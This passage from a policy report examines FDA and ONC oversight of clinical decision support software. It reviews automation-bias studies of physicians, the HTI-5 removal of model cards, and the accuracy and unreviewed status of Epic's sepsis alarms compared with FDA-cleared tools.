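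In the trial, 20 hours of training and the freedom to ignore the software were not enough to protect these doctors from automation bias. Patel also concludes that automation bias "isn't an education problem", but the trial can't show this because every participant had taken the course, and untrained physicians might have done even worse.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health care professionals that compared correct AI advice, incorrect AI advice and no advice. According to the review, correct advice increased the probability of an accurate decision tenfold. That figure probably refers to odds, since a tenfold increase in probability would require unaided accuracy of 10% or less. Incorrect advice reduced accuracy significantly below the unaided level.

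The same review reports that people defer to software more when its output is harder to verify, which supports the FDA's preference for clear inputs and accessible sources. The review also reports that visual or written explanations of the output do not consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong recommendations.

In a newer experiment, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 72 AI-trained physicians to two groups. Both could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases, three of which had deliberate errors in the recommendations. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a numerical rating with a traffic-light colour. The rating was the average of judgements from three language models of different families. This extra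 information did help: reviewers who did not know which group each physician was in scored that group's diagnostic reasoning significantly higher.

A red light shows a doctor which answers need closer checking, but it gives her no medical basis for the recommendation. She is relying on three more models to decide when to doubt the first. That may be a good way to reduce errors, but it would not satisfy Criterion 4 by itself. The study design also can't separate the benefit of the case-by-case ratings from that of the general accuracy figure.

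All these experiments used simulated cases, and the researchers made errors common to measure the response. Wrong advice appeared in half the cases in both language-model trials. Doctors might become less watchful if errors were rarer, although fewer patients would be exposed to them. According to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, most randomised evidence on language models comes from written cases or structured tasks, not live consultations.

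That paper also cites an earlier trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, even though the model performed well alone. Besides following bad advice, doctors can evidently ignore good advice. None of these experiments gave clinicians all the information that the FDA recommends under Criterion 4, so they don't show how much that information helps. Research on language models has focused more on whether the diagnosis is right than on how the accompanying explanation affects the doctor, according to *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*.

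### Intended reliance and actual reliance

These results do not necessarily keep software from meeting Criterion 4, which depends on intent rather than on whether clinicians catch errors. The software must be intended to enable an independent review, "so that it is not the intent" that the clinician relies primarily on the recommendation. A developer could supply all the recommended information, learn that most users accept the top option within seconds, and still argue that its software is not a device.

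That argument might fail, because a product's design and marketing are evidence of intent. A screen with a large button to accept the top option and the reasons hidden three menus away suggests that the maker does not expect clinicians to review them. An advertisement promising that doctors will no longer need to read the guidelines suggests the same. But it would be difficult to reclassify a well-designed product on this basis, even if its users were careless.

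Focusing on intent makes sense because how much clinicians rely on a program depends on staffing, experience and the time of night, none of which the developer controls. If actual reliance determined whether a program was a device, the same program could be a device in a rushed emergency department but not in a quiet clinic. A strict limit on reliance could also leave almost no software exempt, judging by how often even very experienced radiologists accepted wrong suggestions.

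Still, the FDA could ask for better evidence without changing the legal test. Its guidance already says that some developers may need usability testing. Such a test could include deliberate mistakes, as the experiments did, and measure how many the intended users notice. If they noticed hardly any, the developer would struggle to argue that its explanations enable an independent review. The FDA does not currently recommend testing with deliberate mistakes.

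Hospitals can also measure reliance after they install a tool. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post about AI in health care, cites figures from WISeR, a Medicare pilot that uses AI to help decide whether to authorise treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and human clinical review raised the share to 84%. The reviewers therefore approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not.

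Those reviewers' job was to check the requests, whereas a doctor has to check software while treating patients. Their decisions also concerned coverage, not diagnosis. The figures show that people can overrule software often when review is a separate task, and an organisation can count how often they do. Device law does not require anyone to keep such a count for non-device decision support.

### The disclosure rule for health records

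Another federal rule required developers to disclose some of the same information, whether or not the software was a device. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, certifies electronic health record systems. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals rely on it to take part in Medicare's interoperability programmes. More than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified products, according to the National Law Review.

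ONC added the disclosure requirement in its HTI-1 rule. Since January 2025, developers of certified systems that supply a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert or a readmission risk score, have had to make 31 "source attributes" available to users, in what many people call a model card. The attributes cover the tool's developer and funding, intended use and patients, known risks, training data, validation and performance, and plans for maintenance and monitoring. Developers also had to apply risk management to these tools.

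The model cards overlap with the FDA's recommendations on purpose, data and validation. They add useful facts that the FDA does not ask for under Criterion 4, such as who paid for the tool. But they describe the model as a whole and don't show how it reached its recommendation for a particular patient, so a tool with a complete model card could still fail Criterion 4.

ONC then proposed dropping the requirement. Its proposed rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (HTI-5), would have removed 34 of the 60 certification criteria and revised seven others, including the one that contained the model cards. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) noted that the proposal would end developers' duty to supply the source attributes.

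The final version, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), was less drastic overall. It removes only 14 criteria, according to Vaidya's *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (2026). But it does remove the model cards. ONC also removed the risk management requirement and the duty to keep the information up to date, as Pennic explains in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026). The rule appeared in the Federal Register on 28 October 2026 and takes effect on 28 December, except for a few provisions that start on 1 January 2027, according to the Government Accountability Office's review, *Department of Health and Human Services*.

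According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care and that the cost of compliance discouraged investment. The health department estimates that the whole rule will save $1.55 billion. ONC also considered the safety of algorithms a matter for the FDA and for the federal rule against discrimination in health care.

The claim that clinicians rarely opened the cards is plausible, and it is also a problem for the FDA. If doctors ignore documents about a model in their record system, they may also ignore those a developer supplies to satisfy Criterion 4. Most public comments nevertheless opposed removing the cards. Some commenters pointed out that the main readers were the hospital staff who choose, buy and oversee software. They have more time than a doctor on a night shift, and they can reject a tool before it reaches patients.

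The argument that safety is the FDA's responsibility is weaker, because the agency does not review non-device decision support. Nonalgorithmic slightly overstates the gap when it writes that the nondiscrimination rule is now the only federal minimum for such tools, since a developer must still meet Criterion 4 to stay outside device law. But the developer judges for itself whether it meets that criterion, and no certification body will check the model card.

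Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to put the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts and to ask for them again whenever the vendor updates the model. A large hospital system can probably insist on this, but a small one may have to accept the vendor's standard contract and is less likely to have staff who can test the software.

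## Alarms for sepsis and patient deterioration

Early-warning software monitors hospital patients for signs that they are becoming dangerously ill. Many hospitals use it for sepsis, a leading cause of death among US inpatients, because early treatment can save lives. The FDA counts sepsis alarms as medical devices, but hundreds of hospitals use one that the agency has apparently never reviewed.

### From the record to an alert

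Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records, includes a sepsis model in its product. The current version dates from 2022. It uses 66 features of the patient's record to recalculate a score between 0 and 100 every 15 minutes, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026). The features include age, diagnoses, laboratory results, vital signs, nurses' assessments, medicines and procedures (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026, *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*).

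A higher score means a higher risk, but a score of 60 does not mean a 60% chance of sepsis. Each hospital chooses a threshold, and when a patient's score reaches it, an alert in the record prompts a clinician to consider treatment.

Lowering the alarm threshold raises sensitivity, the share of patients who develop sepsis that the alarm catches. It also produces more alerts for patients who don't develop sepsis, which lowers specificity, the share of those patients who get no alert. A nurse who receives an alert mostly wants to know how likely it is to be right. This probability, called the positive predictive value, depends on sensitivity, specificity and how common sepsis is.

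Hospitals can also retrain the model on their own patients' data and mute repeat alerts for several hours, so two hospitals with the same product can have quite different alarms.

### Urgent decisions

The FDA's current position is that software does not meet Criterion 4 if its maker intends it for "a critical, time-sensitive task or decision". The agency argues that urgency leaves clinicians too little time to check the software's reasoning, and that it increases automation bias because people can't stop to consider other information. Critics dispute whether the statute supports this position. The FDA does not define "time-sensitive" in minutes or hours.

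Eleven of the FDA's 32 examples of device functions involve urgent decisions. An alarm for sepsis or stroke fails Criteria 3 and 4 even if it uses only ordinary medical information. Software that alerts staff to deterioration using hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings also fails Criteria 1 and 2, because the readings form a pattern. Software that predicts hospital admission for heart failure from daily readings meets Criteria 1 and 2 but fails Criteria 3 and 4.

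Simple software can be a medical device, even if a doctor might be able to work through its algorithm on paper. One example is a scoring algorithm that uses a radiologist's report on a suspected stroke patient to identify whether the doctor should start a particular drug. Another is software that indicates whether to transfer a stroke patient to a major centre.

All eleven examples also fail Criterion 3, so urgency is never the only reason the software counts as a device. The rule implies that software offering a sensible list of options for an emergency would fail Criterion 4. But the FDA also says that software that groups standard orders for patients entering critical care can meet the first three criteria, and those decisions are often urgent. Perhaps the difference is that order sets follow guidelines the staff already know, and the software doesn't have to detect anything.

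The FDA's enforcement discretion for single recommendations doesn't cover these alarms, because they fail Criterion 4 as well as Criterion 3.

### One model in several versions

Suppose a company's model uses age, diagnoses, laboratory results and vital signs to estimate a patient's risk of dying or needing intensive care. The company clearly explains to doctors how the model reached each estimate, so urgency is the only reason the model could fail Criterion 4.

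In the first version, the model runs once while a doctor is planning a patient's discharge. It uses the latest test results and vital signs to estimate the risk over the next 30 days, then lists follow-up options, such as an early clinic visit or a call from a nurse. This version is probably not a device, because the inputs are point-in-time measurements, the output is a list, and the doctor has time to read the explanation. If it shows only the risk percentage, it fails Criterion 3 but could qualify for enforcement discretion.

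The heart-failure example leaves some doubt even here, because the FDA calls that prediction time-critical without saying how far ahead the software looks. A company selling the discharge version would be wise to state the 30-day period clearly and avoid suggesting that immediate action is needed.

Adding a pop-up to the discharge version would not necessarily change its status, because an alert is not automatically a device function, as the low-potassium warning shows. A pop-up with the same follow-up options should be acceptable, but one with an instruction to cancel the discharge would probably be a directive.

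Now the company runs the model every hour on the ward and adds the score to the nurses' patient list, without an alarm. If the model uses hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings, it fails Criteria 1 and 2. The single score fails Criterion 3. Criterion 4 is less certain. The FDA can infer the intended use from the design, and the company has little reason to update a score every hour unless somebody is meant to act on it within hours. However, the company might say that nurses use the list to plan the next shift, which isn't urgent.

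With an alarm, the hourly version clearly fails Criterion 4 too.

| Version | Criteria 1 and 2 | Criterion 3 | Criterion 4 | Likely status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At discharge, list of options | Pass | Pass | Pass | Not a device |
| At discharge, single risk score | Pass | Fail | Pass | Device, but probably under enforcement discretion |
| Hourly readings, score on a list | Fail | Fail | Doubtful | Device |
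| Hourly readings, alarm | Fail | Fail | Fail | Device |

The guidance defines a pattern by the measurements staff take, not by how often the software calculates. A model that updates its score every hour could therefore still meet Criterion 1 if its only new information is a daily blood test. It might even qualify for enforcement discretion if it had no alarm and a convincing non-urgent purpose. An alarm for deterioration would make it a device whatever data it used.

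### The first Epic model

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. It was a regression model, which adds up weighted facts about the patient, much like the mammography formula in the previous section.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with outcomes for 27,697 patients over 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7%. The model's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

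At a threshold of 6, the model generated alerts in 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total. It caught 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%, and missed the other 1,709. The other 6,128 stays with alerts did not involve sepsis, so there were about seven false alarms for every correct one.

Some of those false alarms were due to the rarity of sepsis. Out of 1,000 hospital stays at Michigan's rate, about 66 would involve sepsis and 934 would not. The model would correctly flag 22 of the 66 and wrongly flag about 159 of the 934. Even if it caught all 66 with the same specificity, it would still produce more than two false alarms for each correct one. If sepsis were half as common, the original model would produce about 15 false alarms for each correct one.

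A correct alert also does not help if the doctor has already recognised the sepsis. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly, or about one for every 38 stays with an alert.

Epic disputed the findings, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis differently, using billing codes. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, he called that definition imprecise and not clinically meaningful. Billing codes are a poor guide to when a patient is becoming septic, which is what a hospital wants to know.

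Later studies mostly supported the Michigan team's findings. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies and found an average AUC of 0.65, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. Results differed greatly between hospitals. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found a sensitivity of 14.7% and a median warning time of zero minutes in two county emergency departments in Texas.

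The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so the software was partly predicting what the doctor had already noticed.

### Version 2

The 2022 version replaced the regression with many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. By August 2025, Epic reported that 731 hospitals were using this version and more than 100 health care organisations still used the original.

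In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the updated model on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems, each of which had retrained it on its own patients. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version at the same sites.

The researchers set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. Between 13% and 26% of the patients it flagged then developed sepsis, roughly twice the share for version 1. The thresholds ranged from a score of 14 to 37, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could catch a very different share of its sepsis cases.

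The 60% sensitivity leaves out some patients. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the study excluded people who met the criteria for sepsis during that hour. They made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. At Michigan, where the share was highest, counting them as missed would reduce the sensitivity to about 42%.

The number of false alarms depends heavily on how researchers count them. Tuttle and colleagues studied 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area, using Epic's model as supplied, before any local retraining. They first took each patient's highest score in the eight hours before sepsis, or over the whole stay if the patient never developed it. With this method, the AUC was 0.86 and there were six false alarms for each correct one.

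They then tested whether an alarm predicted sepsis within the next eight hours, which is closer to what a nurse needs to know when it goes off. The AUC fell to 0.62, and there were 24 false alarms for each correct one. A hospital can count by stay to estimate how many patients will need attention at some point, but a nurse has to deal with each alert as it appears.

Wong and colleagues recommend muting repeat alerts to reduce interruptions, but acknowledge that this can't make the remaining alerts more accurate. In Boston, muting the alarm for eight hours after each alert lowered the AUC to 0.53, little better than chance. Tuttle and colleagues suggest that muting the alarm after an early false alert can block a later one that would have been useful.

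Dutta and colleagues ran a locally trained copy of version 2 at Mass General Brigham, also in the Boston area, without showing its scores to clinicians. This avoided a problem in the four-system study, where alerts might have prompted the orders for tests and antibiotics that the researchers then used to identify sepsis. In 198,494 encounters, a threshold that caught 82% of cases flagged about nine patients for each one with sepsis. The median warning came 3.4 hours before the patient met the definition of sepsis.

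They also scored the same predictions against three standard definitions of sepsis. Depending on the definition, the number of cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832, and the AUC from 0.85 to 0.94. Epic and the Michigan researchers had disagreed partly for this reason. Anyone evaluating a sepsis model still has to choose a definition, and the choice can make the same software look good or mediocre.

The warning times are relevant to the FDA's rule about urgency. At the four health systems, the median warning time ranged from 1.9 to 10.3 hours before the patient met the criteria. A doctor with several hours could read an explanation of the score, but she doesn't know whether a particular alert comes ten hours early or ten minutes early. Dutta and colleagues cite research in which each hour's delay in treatment is associated with a 4% increase in deaths. Treating the whole category as urgent therefore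 seems reasonable, even if many alerts leave time to think.

### When alerts help patients

An alarm with many false alerts can still be worthwhile if checking them is quick. If a nurse needs five minutes to assess a patient, finding one patient with sepsis at Mass General Brigham's rate would take about 45 minutes of nursing time, which many hospitals would accept. At 24 false alarms for each correct one, it would take more than two hours, and nurses might start ignoring the alerts. A hospital can't determine from accuracy figures alone whether an alarm will improve patients' outcomes.

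The best-known evidence of benefit comes from a 2022 study of the Targeted Real-Time Early Warning System (TREWS), which Johns Hopkins University researchers developed. The study covered more than 764,000 patient encounters at five hospitals. Patients with sepsis were 18% less likely to die in hospital when clinicians acted on the alerts, according to CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*.

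This result is encouraging, but it does not show that installing the alarm cuts deaths by 18%. The figure depends on what clinicians did after an alert, and nobody randomly assigned them to respond or not. They may have responded faster to patients with clear symptoms, or on wards with more staff, and those patients might have done better anyway.

Randomised evidence is rarer. Wong and colleagues cite a randomised trial in an emergency department that used a sepsis alert for clinicians and pharmacists to get antibiotics to patients sooner. Their own study of Epic's second version did not measure deaths, and they call for research that does.

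### Alarms the FDA has reviewed

The FDA created a device type for sepsis software in April 2024, when it authorised Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore through the De Novo route. The software uses up to 22 inputs from a patient's record to place the patient in one of four risk categories. It makes a single assessment and is only for patients whose doctor already suspects sepsis and has ordered a blood culture. In a validation study of 746 patients, its AUC was 0.81, against a target of more than 0.75, according to Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore*.

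The order from the FDA (2024) put this type of software in class II and allowed it to include alarms. Makers of similar tools need 510(k) clearance and have to meet special controls, including these:

- they must test the software on representative patients whose data they did not use to train it;
- they must justify how they decided which patients really had sepsis;
- they must test whether the intended users can use the software and interpret its output correctly;
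- they must monitor its performance after sale and tell users how well it currently works.

The FDA next cleared a version of TREWS by this route, on 30 April 2026, as the Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device, named after the company that sells it. Unlike ImmunoScore, it monitors every adult patient continuously, whether or not anyone suspects sepsis. According to the FDA, it uses 115 inputs, displays the flag "Sepsis Risk High" in the record, and summarises the clinical factors that may have contributed.

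Innolitics' *Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device* reprints the test results. In 7,732 encounters, the software flagged 185 of 233 patients with sepsis, a sensitivity of 79.4%, and its specificity was 89.5%. Of its 1,895 individual flags, 11.7% were correct, or between seven and eight false flags for each correct one.

The company aimed to show, with 95% confidence, that the sensitivity was above 80%. It fell short, but the FDA cleared the device based on the evidence as a whole. One consideration was that sepsis was less common among the device's patients than among those who get ImmunoScore, which makes false flags more likely.

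The main results look like this when counted by hospital stay or encounter:

| Model and study | Patients with sepsis | Sensitivity | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic version 1, Michigan | 7% | 33% | 12% |
| Epic version 2, Wong and colleagues | 2–6% | 60%, set by the researchers | 13–26% |
| Epic version 2, Dutta and colleagues | 3% | 82% | 11% |
| Epic version 2, Tuttle and colleagues | 3% | 62% | 15% |
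| Bayesian Health | 3% | 79% | 19%, calculated from the published counts |

Bayesian Health's result looks better than the one from Mass General Brigham, which had a similar sensitivity and a similar share of patients with sepsis. However, the company counted a flag as correct if it came up to 24 hours before or after the onset of sepsis. The Epic studies were meant to count only flags raised before onset. In addition, physicians decided which of Bayesian Health's patients had sepsis, whereas the Epic studies applied fixed rules to the medical record. A fair ranking would require running both models on the same patients.

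Bayesian Health hopes that clearance will also help it qualify for an extra Medicare payment for new technology, according to Medical Device Network.

The FDA had authorised software for other kinds of deterioration before it dealt with sepsis. The Acumen Hypotension Prediction Index, which received De Novo authorisation in 2018, analyses the arterial pressure waveform to warn that a patient's blood pressure may soon fall. Because it analyses a waveform, it fails Criterion 1 and would be a device even without the rule on urgency. CLEW's software, which predicts unstable circulation in intensive-care patients, received 510(k) clearance in 2021.

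### Alarms without authorisation

CIDRAP describes Bayesian Health's product as the first AI-based early-warning system for sepsis to receive FDA clearance. If that is right, Epic's sepsis model did not have clearance the previous summer, when its second version had reached 731 hospitals and its first had been in use for about seven years.

A vendor in this position seems to have only a weak argument that it supplies just a score and that the hospital creates the alarm by choosing a threshold. According to Tuttle and colleagues, Epic recommended a threshold of 25 for initial evaluation of version 2. A single score for a specific disease also fails Criterion 3, whoever chooses the threshold.

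The FDA does not appear to have taken public action against Epic or any hospital over a sepsis model. Its known warning letters about health software concern other products. In 2023 it sent one to Abiomed, a maker of heart pumps. Medtech Insight's *Abiomed Letter Underscores Questions On FDA’s Clinical Decision Support Guidance* links that letter to industry complaints that the guidance goes too far. According to Hogan Lovells, the FDA sent another in August 2025 to the maker of SeniorLife.AI, a mobile app that predicts falls and looks for early signs of Alzheimer's disease.

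This silence does not amount to enforcement discretion, which the FDA announces. The agency has instead listed sepsis alarms among the functions on which it intends to focus its oversight. A vendor selling one without authorisation is therefore relying on the agency's inaction, and would have no policy to cite if the agency acted.

The rules are even less clear for hospitals that build their own alarms. The guidance does not explain how the FDA treats a hospital that writes software only for its own patients. The agency considered exempting such systems in 1997 but never issued the policy. It is also unclear who is responsible when a hospital changes how a vendor's model performs by retraining it.

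### Whether review would help

Epic's first model is the strongest argument for review. Hospitals used it for about three years before the Michigan study showed that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases at Michigan. The special controls now in force would have required Epic to justify its definition of sepsis before selling the model, and a reviewer could have questioned the billing codes and the use of antibiotic orders. Singh similarly called for more regulatory oversight of clinical software, as Medical Xpress' *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* (2021) reported.

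FDA review also makes evidence public. For example, anyone can read that 11.7% of Bayesian Health's flags were correct and that the company missed its target. Epic gives customers the full details of how it developed its model, and outsiders have had to wait for hospitals to publish their own tests. Wong and colleagues note that many hospitals install such tools without testing them first. For those hospitals, an FDA review might be the only independent check.

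Suchi Saria, who developed TREWS, argues that clinical AI should have to meet the same validation standard her product did, according to Healthcare Dive. She may be right, but she has a commercial interest in that view, since her company has already paid for the process and its largest competitor apparently hasn't.

The same product also shows the downside of review. The FDA took 420 days to clear it, compared with an average of 130 for submissions to the same panel, according to 510k Database. The study linking its alerts to fewer deaths appeared about four years before clearance. If the five hospitals had waited for clearance, they could not have produced that evidence from routine care, and some of their patients might have died without the alerts.

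Retraining a model on local data probably improves its accuracy, but it could require a new 510(k) unless a predetermined change control plan covers it. Bayesian Health's clearance does not include such a plan, according to FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database. If a vendor had to freeze its model to keep its clearance, hospitals might get a reviewed product that suited their patients less well.

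The four health systems depended on Epic's alerts for patient care, so they could not test both versions of the model silently. If strict enforcement made them switch the model off, they might go back to simple scores based on vital signs and a few blood tests, which Wong and colleagues consider less accurate than version 2.

A hospital that builds its own model would find review even harder. It has no sales to cover the cost of a submission, and the people who maintain the software may also have to write the submission. Some of the best sepsis models began in university hospitals. Wong and colleagues rate the second version of Epic's model below three university models: TREWS, COMPOSER and Sepsis Watch.

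On balance, the case for review is strong for a model that one company sells to hundreds of hospitals, because a design mistake affects patients at all of them and the company can spread the cost of review across its customers. The case is weaker for a hospital that builds an alarm for its own wards, provided that it tests the alarm properly and can turn it off.

Neither kind of hospital can rely on review alone. Version 2's results varied so much across four health systems that the average would have been misleading for at least one of them. Singh also wanted more open-source models that hospitals could easily test and turn off if they proved useless. That would help a hospital with its own data scientists more than a small one, which would still need someone to run the tests.

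## Whether the FDA reads the exemption too narrowly

Congress exempted some decision support software from device law in 2016. The FDA has since published four versions of its guidance on the exemption's scope: drafts in 2017 and 2019, a final text in 2022 and a revision in January 2026. Software companies, hospitals, law firms and a senator have accused the agency of reclaiming much of the authority Congress removed. Most of their criticism concerns the 2022 text. There are also serious arguments for a narrow exemption, and no court appears to have decided the matter.

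### From the first draft to the 2022 text

The FDA's 2017 draft guidance covered software for both patients and clinicians. Software for clinicians was exempt only if they could reach the same recommendations on their own from public sources. Companies complained that this test did not account for risk. Software that gave unexplained advice about hay fever would have counted as a device, just like software that chose cancer drugs without explanation.

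In 2019 the FDA responded with a second draft that used risk tiers from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators. The tiers depend on how serious the patient's condition is and whether the software's output is meant to treat or diagnose the patient, to guide the next step in care, or only to inform the clinician. The FDA proposed to exercise enforcement discretion over software that only informed clinicians about non-serious conditions, even if they could not review the basis for its advice.

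Hospitals also objected during these years. The Federation of American Hospitals (FAH, 2020) argued that the FDA's draft policy strayed from the statute's wording and that over-regulation could deprive patients of the software's benefits. According to ASHE, a society for hospital engineers, the American Hospital Association feared that many algorithms already in use would need FDA approval.

The final guidance of September 2022 differed greatly from the draft, as the title of Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Significantly Revised Final Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance* (2022) suggests. According to National Law Review, the FDA dropped the draft's risk tiers, its enforcement discretion for low-risk tools and its coverage of software for patients. The agency also expanded its explanation of Criterion 3 to address urgency and the difference between a recommendation and a directive.

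The FDA said it removed the international framework in response to comments on the draft, according to Medmarc's *FDA Encountering Strong Opposition to CDS Final Guidance*. The framework was hard to defend as an interpretation of the exemption, because the four criteria do not mention risk. But the agency could have kept its lenient policy for low-risk tools, since enforcement discretion applies to software that is legally a device.

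### The industry petition

On 6 February 2023 the Clinical Decision Support Coalition asked the FDA to rescind the 2022 guidance and propose a new version. Bradley Merrill Thompson, the coalition's general counsel and a lawyer at Epstein Becker Green, filed the request as a citizen petition (docket FDA-2023-P-0422), which anyone can formally submit to the agency. The coalition's members include developers of previously unregulated decision support, makers of IT infrastructure and makers of regulated devices, according to FDAnews' *Coalition Challenges FDA's Clinical Decision Software Guidance*.

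The coalition formed in 2012, after an FDA workshop on decision support. *Industry group petitions FDA to withdraw CDS guidance* (Al-Faruque, 2023) reports that it wanted the agency not to regulate software that was "suitably transparent". The coalition reasoned that if a doctor can see how software reached its advice and draw her own conclusion, the doctor is responsible for any mistake, and state medical boards already oversee doctors' mistakes. The FDA declined the proposal, so the coalition took it to Congress. The coalition says its efforts led to the 2016 exemption.

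This history helps explain Criterion 4, which closely resembles the coalition's proposal. It is weaker evidence about the rest of the exemption, because Congress departed from what the coalition wanted by also excluding software that analyses images, signals or patterns, however transparent that software is.

The petition's main legal argument is that the FDA added conditions Congress did not write, including one about single recommendations. The statute's exemption covers software that supports or provides "recommendations" and sets no minimum number for each patient. The coalition wanted the FDA to confirm that exempt software can recommend a single diagnosis or treatment.

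Enzyme's *CDS Coalition Seeks to Reverse FDA Final Guidance for CDS* (2023), a company blog post, illustrates the problem with a cardiology guideline for atrial fibrillation. The guideline recommends newer anticoagulants over warfarin for most patients, but prefers warfarin for those with a prosthetic heart valve or a badly narrowed mitral valve. A program that applied the guideline correctly to a patient with a prosthetic valve would name one drug and so fail Criterion 3.

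The coalition also objected to the FDA's definition of "medical information about a patient." In 2022 the agency limited the term to information that professionals normally discuss, a limit that does not appear in the statute.

The coalition also argued that the public never had a proper chance to comment on the new conditions, because the 2019 draft did not mention automation bias and a final text has to be a logical outgrowth of the draft. Courts apply that rule to binding regulations, but federal law generally exempts guidance from it, so the argument works only if a court finds that the guidance is in effect a binding regulation. Thompson knows this area well. He wrote on JD Supra that a petition he filed in 1995 led the FDA to adopt its rules for issuing guidance.

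Fox reports in *CDS Coalition requests FDA rescind final decision support guidance* that the coalition also accused the FDA of an "end run" around the process Congress created for bringing exempt software back under device law. That process requires evidence of likely serious harm, public comment and a final order. The accusation depends on the coalition's other arguments, because the process applies only to software that meets the exemption. If a program fails one of the criteria, the FDA can regulate it without an order.

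The coalition cited the FDA's own reports on exempt software to argue that there was no safety problem to solve. The 2020 report identified four adverse events, and the 2022 report added none, according to Medmarc. A later FDA report again found more benefits than risks. But these reports cover functions that Congress has exempted, while the dispute is about software that the FDA considers outside the exemption. Device law also doesn't require makers of exempt software to report harm, so the count could be low because few injuries occurred or because few were reported.

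The coalition's two remaining arguments are about who should regulate. It predicted that the FDA would receive more submissions than the agency could handle, which is a good reason to set priorities but has little bearing on what the statute means. It also argued that the guidance unconstitutionally intrudes on the states' power to regulate medical practice. Barbara Evans, a law professor and critic of the guidance, says courts have been unreceptive to that kind of argument.

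### Which criterion urgency belongs to

Under the 2022 guidance, software met Criterion 3 only if its maker did not intend it to support time-critical decisions. Thompson had argued before he filed the petition that this condition added a requirement to the statute, according to Epstein Becker Green.

Under the statute, software meets Criterion 3 if it supports or provides recommendations to a professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition. Urgent advice is still a recommendation. If a colleague suggests that a doctor give an antibiotic within ten minutes, the doctor has received a recommendation, though she has little time to assess it. The lack of time matters to Criterion 4, which requires that she be able to review the basis for the advice.

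A tool's exemption can depend on whether urgency counts under Criterion 3 or Criterion 4. If it counts under Criterion 3, a tool for urgent decisions fails no matter how good its explanation is. If it counts under Criterion 4, the maker could still try to show that a clinician has time to check the explanation.

A test based on the time needed for review would distinguish between urgent programs that a ban on all urgent uses would treat alike. In one of the FDA's examples, a program uses a patient's symptoms, earlier diagnosis and blood level of digoxin to assess the likelihood of poisoning by that drug, and indicates an antidote for patients at high risk. If the program displayed those three facts beside the relevant lines of a treatment guideline, an emergency doctor might check them in under a minute. She could not do the same for a model that combined dozens of inputs in a way nobody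 could easily explain.

The coalition asked for something close to such a test. According to the trade publication MedTech Dive, it wanted the FDA to say that urgency would not automatically make software a device.

In January 2026 the FDA moved urgency from Criterion 3 to Criterion 4 but kept a nearly absolute rule against exempting urgent tools. The coalition therefore won its argument about which criterion should cover urgency but gained little in practice. FDA Law Blog points out that urgent tools were devices before the change and still are. Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, a consultancy's briefing, warns that many readers have wrongly taken the change to mean urgent tools can now be exempt.

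Developers may have a little room to argue for the exemption, because the guidance allows alternative approaches to Criterion 4 if they enable an independent review. The maker of the digoxin program could argue that its display does this, but that would contradict the FDA's stated view and an example that lists such a program as a device.

Moving urgency to Criterion 4 also limits the new enforcement discretion for single recommendations, which excuses a failure of Criterion 3 only if the software meets the other criteria. If urgency had stayed under Criterion 3 alone, makers of sepsis alarms could have argued that the discretion covered them. The FDA does not give this as its reason for the move, but this limit makes the correction of 29 January more useful than it looks. That reissue deleted leftover references to time-critical decisions on two pages, in line with the move.

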